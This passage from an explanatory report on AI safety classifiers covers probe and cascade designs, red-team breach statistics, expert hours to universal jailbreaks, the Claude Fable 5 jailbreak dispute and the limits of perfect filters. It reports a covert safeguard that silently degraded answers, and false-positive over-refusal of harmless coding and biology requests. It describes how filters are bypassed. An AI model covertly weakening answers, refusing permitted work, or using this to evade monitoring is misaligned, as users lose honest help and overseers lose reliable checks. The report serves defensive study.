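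The 2026 design replaces both filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer, together with the prompt, as the model generates it. This classifier needed no special training. The researchers used their standard input classifier and kept running it after the model began to answer.

Paid attackers tested the old design, which used separate filters, and the new exchange classifier by trying to get answers to eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates.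 Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the separate filters, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### A cheap first check

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so a developer can save money by checking them all cheaply and sending only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. If the first check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $p$ of traffic, the average cost is

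$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2 .$$

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, total compute is $C = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. The first check accounts for 77% of that, so the best way to save more is to reduce the compute it uses. The production version replaces it with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. This lowers $C$ to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the eightfold saving in the paper.

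Newer models and better software also helped. Altogether, the production version needs about 3.5% of the computing power of the separate filters. If those filters still added about 24% to the computing power needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new system would add less than 1%.

A cascade has one obvious weakness. An attack that the first check misses never reaches the second, however good the second is:

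$$P(\text{blocked}) = P(\text{passed on}) \times P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{passed on}).$$

Bayoumi and colleagues had this problem with their risk classifier. Anthropic addresses it by setting the first threshold low. The production probe sends about 110 exchanges to the next stage for every one that the system finally refuses. This rate is tolerable because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some computing time and doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

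### How the probe works

The probe uses the activations that the model computes anyway. Let $\psi_t$ be the activations at token $t$, joined end to end from all the model's layers. With learned weights $W$ and a constant $b$, the probe calculates a raw score $z_t$ and turns it into a probability of harm:

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}} .$$

The simple probe in the first section averaged over a whole text and gave one verdict. This one gives a new score at every token, so the software can act in the middle of an answer. It also creates a new risk, since a single odd token could interrupt a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the scores of the latest $M$ tokens:

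$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k} .$$

They found that a window of $M = 16$ tokens worked best. If one token scores 12 and the 15 before it score −2 each, that token alone would give a probability of harm close to 100%, but the average score of about −1.1 gives 25%. When the probe is in use, a running average that favours recent tokens replaces the fixed window, because it requires the software to store only one number.

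Training also has to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange. Two conversations may open with the same harmless sentences, after which one turns to weapons and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would treat the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and so push the probe towards 50% on text that is perfectly innocent. The researchers avoid this with a weighted loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

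$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}} .$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns more probability to the wrong answer. The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how much more weight higher scores get.

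If a harmful exchange has two positions, a harmless opening that scores −3 and a harmful passage that scores 3, the opening gets only 0.25% of the weight, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring it as harmless. If the whole exchange were harmless, the mistaken score of 3 would get 99.75% of the weight, and training would correct it strongly. This weighting suits a filter that can end an answer at its first flag.

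In the researchers' example, based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used in training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving out the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers made the probe perform worse. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it is less suitable as the only filter.

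The test used saved attacks, which could not adapt to the probe. Kramár and colleagues' probes did little against adaptive attacks, so the 1.4% is probably too optimistic for a live attacker.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either did alone. Their scores on the attacks were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the activations carry information the text classifiers miss. Karne, by contrast, found almost no benefit from pairing monitors. The attacks may explain the difference, since Karne used plain requests in mild wording and Anthropic's attackers used elaborate disguises. For exchanges that the probe passes on, the production version combines the two scores as

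$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

The safeguards against hacking that Anthropic later launched with Claude Fable 5 also rely on safety classifiers.

### Four systems compared

The table gives the results for all four systems. The 95% intervals are exact intervals for rare-event counts, calculated from the published numbers of breaches and attempts.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
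|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The production version has the lowest breach rate, and the researchers call its robustness the strongest of the four, but the data are too thin to establish that. Its interval overlaps heavily with that of the separate filters, and a test comparing its 1 breach with their 13 gives a p-value of about 0.3. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a difference at least this large would appear in about three out of ten comparisons. If the production version had also faced 695,000 attempts and suffered only three breaches, the p-value would have been about 0.02.

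Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if attempts were independent. One participant can make thousands of related attempts, and a single idea can lead to several breaches.

The tests of the four systems also used three different Claude models. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with grading guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped or encouraged attackers. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for methods that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged some attacks that would have counted as serious breaches, so the net effect is unclear.

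The time to a breach is even weaker evidence. The one serious breach of the production version took 30 hours, which the researchers note is the longest time to a first breach among the four systems. But the fastest of 13 breaches will usually be faster than a single breach, even if every attacker works at the same pace. The researchers prefer the breach rate because the other measures depend more on how much testing took place.

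The saving in computing power is much better established, and there was no sign that it weakened security. A 96% cut may determine whether a company that has to check every conversation uses such a filter.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for the separate filters in its own comparison. The paper compares its rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which may make the improvement for ordinary users look larger. The production version refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the result.

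At that rate, somebody who sends 20 messages a day would get three or four refusals a year if refusals were spread evenly across users. Toxicologists and virologists will get many more. The 0.05% also includes correct refusals, though probably as a small share. If 1 message in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the filter caught every one, only 2% of its refusals would be correct.

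No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that drew answers from the two-stage cascade as detailed as an unguarded model's. According to a footnote, however, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper reports no such result for the production version. This may be because that version is stronger or because experts tested it less, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

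### When an attack spoils the answer

A jailbreak that gets past a filter can still be of little use to the attacker if it makes the model less competent. A model is more likely to make mistakes when it has to decode a scattered question and disguise its answer. The researchers measured this effect by applying two attacks to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack, and 49% under the other.

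Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model normally scores 49 percentage points above that. It kept about 15% of that margin under the first attack and about half under the second. An amateur who relied on the first attack would get mostly wrong answers without knowing which were wrong.

Forcing attackers into elaborate disguises has this benefit, but developers can't rely on it. As the researchers say, the large gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers can probably find others that do less damage to the model's performance. Neither attack used disguises that depend on the prompt, and multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to how well a model explains laboratory work.

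Other attacks have barely reduced the model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak that the company found by automated search. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so only the filters could stop the attack. In the first round of internal tests with the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks. After OpenAI added further protections, it succeeded on none.

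### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak probably exists for any current system, so the time needed to find one may be a more useful measure than whether anyone has. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, uses this measure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's experts attacked the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack still worked. Breaking the second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

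The increase is encouraging, but it rests on one successful attack against each system. The times also aren't directly comparable, because the 10 minutes went into applying a known attack, which anyone can look up, while the seven hours went into inventing one, which takes skill. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work at AISI, Davies (2025) calls hours "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is looking for better ones.

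The figure also applies only to a narrow subject. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' spending on safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, GPQA scores explained less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance.

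AISI's hours are not directly comparable with the totals from Anthropic's bounty programmes. The 1,736 hours spent attacking the production version include time spent by participants who failed, while AISI counts the time its own successful experts needed. AISI's hours are better compared with the 30 hours that the one successful participant reported. AISI's testers can also have unusual help. OpenAI, for example, gave them prototypes of its safeguards and access to its safety monitor's reasoning, and let them switch off some protections. An outsider of equal skill would probably need longer, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

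Delaying attackers has some value even if every system eventually breaks. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can give governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous skill becomes cheap and widely available. The delay may be short for some attackers, though. A government can easily spare seven hours of expert work, and once somebody publishes the jailbreak, the next user needs only minutes. How quickly the developer notices and patches a jailbreak may then matter more than how long it took to find.

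AISI says the jailbreaks it develops yield answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. This result is worse for defenders than that of Anthropic's GPQA test and suggests that skilled attackers can avoid much of the loss of competence. The 40-fold comparison measured only whether the models complied, not how useful their answers were.

Later results are mixed. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026, and it added classifiers that read the model's activations and pause an answer for a second check. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's skills intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Hacking is harder to filter than biology because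 so many legitimate requests look much the same, so AISI's quick successes don't mean that safeguards have got worse since the biology tests.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the earlier family. This comparison between two of its own models can't be converted into expert hours.

Automation may also make expert hours harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When programs do most of the searching, the number of queries and accounts they need may measure a system's security better than the hours an expert spends.

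## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn over a jailbreak

Safety classifiers were also the main safeguard on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and switched off worldwide three days later. The US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its filters. Anthropic says the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models, while officials considered it a threat to national security. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and much of the public account of the dispute comes from unnamed sources.

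### One model at two levels of access

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, companies that would use the model to fix their own systems before criminals had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the project began with 12 US technology and financial firms and then added about 40 more.

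The June release offered a newer model in two versions. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking. Everyone else got Fable 5, the same model with classifiers to detect requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

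Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. If the rate were exactly 5% and switches were spread evenly across users, someone with ten sessions a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one switch that week. But biologists had far more switches than other users, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

Before the release, outside participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. That result is compatible with a rate of about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours, by the same calculation as for the Constitutional Classifiers prototype. The UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said at launch that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It hoped to make them slow and costly enough to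 catch before anyone used them widely.

### Hidden and visible safeguards

Fable 5 also launched with the hidden safeguard described in the first section, which weakened answers for people who seemed to be working on frontier AI development. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Anthropic argued that enforcing the restriction through safeguards would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

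*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the protests that followed within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's research. On 10 June the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible.

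Hiding the intervention denied attackers the feedback that a notice gives. If each prompt reveals whether the filter reacted, ten prompts can in principle distinguish between $2^{10}$, or 1,024, explanations of what it reacts to. Without notices, the attacker has to judge from the model's answer alone whether the safeguard intervened. This is harder but often possible, because someone who asked for code can run it or compare it with another model's.

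An honest user has no reason to make that comparison. An engineer who asks why a training run is slow and gets a deliberately weak answer may assume the problem is hard and spend a week on the wrong fix. If the block had been visible, they would have switched to another tool within a minute. Users also can't report harm they don't notice, as with the worse answers in the Gandalf experiment.

The safeguard was expected to affect only 0.03% of traffic, but most of that would come from AI developers. If they sent 1% of all requests and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would affect 3% of their requests. Developers who knew about it would also have reason to suspect that any poor answer had been weakened.

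### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was an early Glasswing member. According to Herrera and Nolan, its researchers found the bypass while testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he worried about the hacking capabilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

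Accounts of the next day differ. Officials say they first asked Anthropic to take both models down voluntarily within 24 hours, and that Anthropic refused, according to Digital Today's summary of Politico's reporting. They had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly when he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

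A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. Another source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

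These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Officials could have urged Anthropic for hours to withdraw the model and still given it only 90 minutes at the end. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic knew enough to fix the problem. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass, but that would not have explained why the government thought the bypass was so dangerous.

The order required government approval before Anthropic could provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone at about 10 p.m.

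Officials had concerns beyond the bypass. One told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, so none posed the same threat. The NSA was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any links to China. Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access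 with it.

Critics of the order doubted both the danger and the legal basis. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not design these powers for publicly accessible AI systems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with the government. Some suspected political motives because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

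### What the bypass produced

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds, more worryingly, that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

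Anthropic then tested other models and reports that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. The results are weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might have found more serious flaws in other code. Officials could reasonably treat a small breach as a sign that larger ones were possible, especially in a model whose full abilities they considered unique. Anthropic could reasonably reply that every model has small breaches, and that recalling a model over each one would stop all releases.

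Anthropic's own rules make it harder to fully accept its description of the episode as "routine defensive" work. After the relaunch, Anthropic published four categories that its hacking classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
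| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained seems to belong in the low-risk category, but the exploit code looks high-risk, even if another model could easily have written it.

The categories are also hard to apply before the model answers. A request to find flaws in a program may turn up a trivial mistake or one that no other model could find, depending on the program, and a classifier that reads only the request cannot predict which. The developer can block the request anyway, as Anthropic often does, or monitor the answer as the model writes it.

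### How a safety margin works

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 rests largely on its safety margin, the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. In a simplified version, a classifier gives each request a danger score, and everything above $D$ is truly dangerous. The developer sets the blocking threshold lower, at $D - m$, where $m$ is the margin. If a jailbreak lowers a request's score by $\delta$, the attacker can get answers to requests with original scores up to

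$$D - m + \delta .$$

As long as $\delta \le m$, nothing above $D$ gets through. The control has failed, but the attacker gets responses only to requests that the developer blocked out of caution. Anthropic puts every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in this minor category.

The margin makes things worse for ordinary users. Suppose scores for harmless computer security questions are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, and $D$ is 7.

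| Margin | Threshold | Harmless security questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 4 | 9.1% |

Each extra point of margin protects against a somewhat stronger jailbreak but blocks four to nine times as many harmless questions. Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5, so it should have expected many complaints.

A margin helps only if the score reflects how dangerous a request is. Karne found in experiments that some filters react strongly to blunt wording, so a dangerous request in mild language could score below the threshold without a jailbreak. A margin also doesn't stop a universal jailbreak that lowers scores by much more than $m$.

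### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work against an attacker who adapts.

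The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 on 26 June for a group of over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Press reports had said that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Officials accepted less than that, since Anthropic still says such guardrails are probably impossible. Besides the new classifier, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

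The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affected programmers who had nothing to do with the bypass. Users had already complained that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

An outside tester found that the restored model was the same but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, according to a developer's blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). Some users concluded instead that the model had become less intelligent.

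Anthropic reduced the false positives in stages. On 7 August it announced that it had rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, and had retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to another model. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no detection rates, so readers can't tell whether the change weakened security.

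Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. MacRumors (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see about 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. If the comparison is with Fable 5 after its July repair, part of that reduction only removes false positives the repair had added. But Fable 5.1 also has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, according to Anthropic's system card. Its classifiers still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider margin given that the new model was better at hacking. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

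Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo attributes the gap to hacking safeguards that still reacted to tasks with no hacking in them. paddo's post also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. That is less dangerous than a successful attack on Fable, but the fallback model still needs its own safeguards.

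The arrangement was much the same when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Flagged hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8 in most Claude applications, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work at the command line, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. This 0.7-point gap is much smaller than the earlier one, but the tests are different, so it doesn't show that the safeguards now interfere less.

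Mythos remains the restricted version. In September only US companies and individuals in Anthropic's trusted-access programmes could use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two verification programmes through which organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access. Two levels of access let a company keep strict filters for the public while giving defenders the model's full abilities. They also make the list of trusted users a security matter, as the dispute over the Korean company showed.

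### Keeping conversations for 30 days

Filters that check one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for patterns across requests, study new jailbreaks and find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log all staff access to it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases.

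The rule applied even to businesses whose contracts had promised that Anthropic would keep nothing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want such a promise. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring now sat close to "potential government visibility". Honest customers lose some privacy even if a filter never flags them, and false-positive rates don't measure that loss.

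Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with Fable 5.1. The customer stores the conversations in cloud infrastructure it controls, and Anthropic's automated monitoring checks them there. This would keep most of the benefit of retention for detecting misuse, provided a dishonest customer could not tamper with the records. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no retention. Anthropic will be less able to detect slow attacks from those accounts, so the risk depends heavily on how carefully it chooses them.

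### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic began drafting its severity scale for hacking jailbreaks after the shutdown, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on the four criteria from the first section: capability gain beyond existing tools ($g$), breadth of targets and tasks ($b$), ease of weaponisation ($w$) and discoverability ($d$). They add the scores and convert the sum to a level. If $L$ is that conversion, then

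$$\text{CJS} \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } g = 0,\\[2pt] \ge L(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g > 0. \end{cases}$$

The second line is an inequality because assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example scores zero because of the first line of the formula. Every scanner now detects that flaw, so $g = 0$ and scoring stops, even if the jailbreak works on the first try or is widely shared online. In December 2021, $g$ would have been above 0, and the assessor would have gone on to the other three criteria.

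Amazon's finding would probably have scored CJS-0 too, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce everything in the report. Officials might have disputed that, but the dispute would have been about one specific question that both sides could have settled by testing other models.

The rule for $g = 0$ is also the scale's main weakness. It grades what the attacker obtained and does not account for what the bypass reveals about the filter. The scale could label a technique informational because it reached only harmless content, even if the technique reliably gets past the filter and deserves urgent attention because it might also reach something dangerous. Assessors can guard against this by trying the technique on harder targets before they score it.

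The starting point also moves quickly. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. By November, the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. When abilities like these become widely available, a jailbreak that unlocks them will get a lower severity score even though it enables the same attacks. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it also means one company's careless release can lower the severity scores for jailbreaks of everyone else's models.

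Adding the scores can also understate how dangerous a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each criterion, even though the first might give an expert attacker a single devastating exploit. The right to raise a level is meant for such cases, but it relies on the assessor's judgement, which a shared scale was supposed to make less important.

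Discoverability also depends on whether the person who found the jailbreak discloses it. The score is 0 if a trusted researcher keeps the technique secret and the maximum once it is public, so a jailbreak can suddenly become more severe without any change to the model.

0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, bases 40% of a jailbreak's score in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* on how many companies and models the technique affects. That helps with deciding whom to warn, but the Anthropic scale is better for judging what an attacker gains.

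### Reporting a jailbreak

Even a good scale is little use if researchers have nowhere to report the jailbreaks they find, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue is normal in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They say only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

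Where programmes exist, participants usually have to sign broad non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. Such agreements can prevent the harm a jailbreak could do if published before the developer patches it, but a permanent ban goes much further than that requires. It may also stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness.

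Developers also grade reports about their own products, often by unpublished rules, and a severe grade makes those products look bad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, partly because it makes the rules public, and want similar scales for other dangers. Under a public scale, developers still decide how much capability an attacker gained, which was the point in dispute over Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore ask for appeals to an independent expert.

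Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, so researchers who need the income may prefer to work on something else or sell the jailbreak.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would grade each report, tell the affected companies and governments at the same time, and allow a limited period for repairs before publication. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988. The clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would make it an attractive target for thieves. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might gain work from such a system.

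The government learned of Amazon's finding from a chief executive's phone call, and officials and Anthropic spent the next day in June arguing about how severe it was, without an independent assessment that both accepted. If a trusted clearinghouse had graded the finding, the government might have given Anthropic a few days to train the new classifier while hundreds of millions of people kept using the model.

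## What can be proved about filters and about permissions

Press reports during the Fable 5 dispute suggested that US officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for some rules about what a model may write, any filter that catches every violation also blocks some text the rule allows. Their proof uses results from the 1930s about the limits of algorithms. Other researchers have proved more useful guarantees for systems that restrict what a model can do, whatever it writes.

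### When a perfect filter exists

Amer and colleagues treat a filter as a program that reads an output and always reaches a decision to block or pass it. A policy is the set $B$ of forbidden outputs. A filter is sound if it blocks everything in $B$, permissive if it passes everything else, and perfect if it does both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a filter that blocks every output is sound and one that blocks nothing is permissive.

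If a model could produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices, then a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text is forbidden. This is close to a restatement, because a perfect filter is such an algorithm. Determining which policies are decidable is harder. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search for them, but a ban on programs that would ever perform some harmful action, such as deleting a user's files, is not.

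### The proof through the halting problem

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such an algorithm $H$ existed, somebody could write a program $D$ that reads the code of any program and uses $H$ to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. $D$ then runs forever if $H$ predicts stopping, and stops if $H$ predicts running forever. When $D$ is given its own code, either prediction is wrong, so $H$ cannot exist.

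A perfect filter for file-deleting programs would solve this same problem:

1. Take any program $M$, and suppose we want to know whether it stops.
2. Write a new program $M'$ that first runs $M$ without touching any files, then deletes the user's files if $M$ stops.
3. Give the text of $M'$ to the filter. $M'$ deletes files exactly when $M$ stops, so a perfect filter blocks $M'$ if $M$ stops and passes it if $M$ runs forever.
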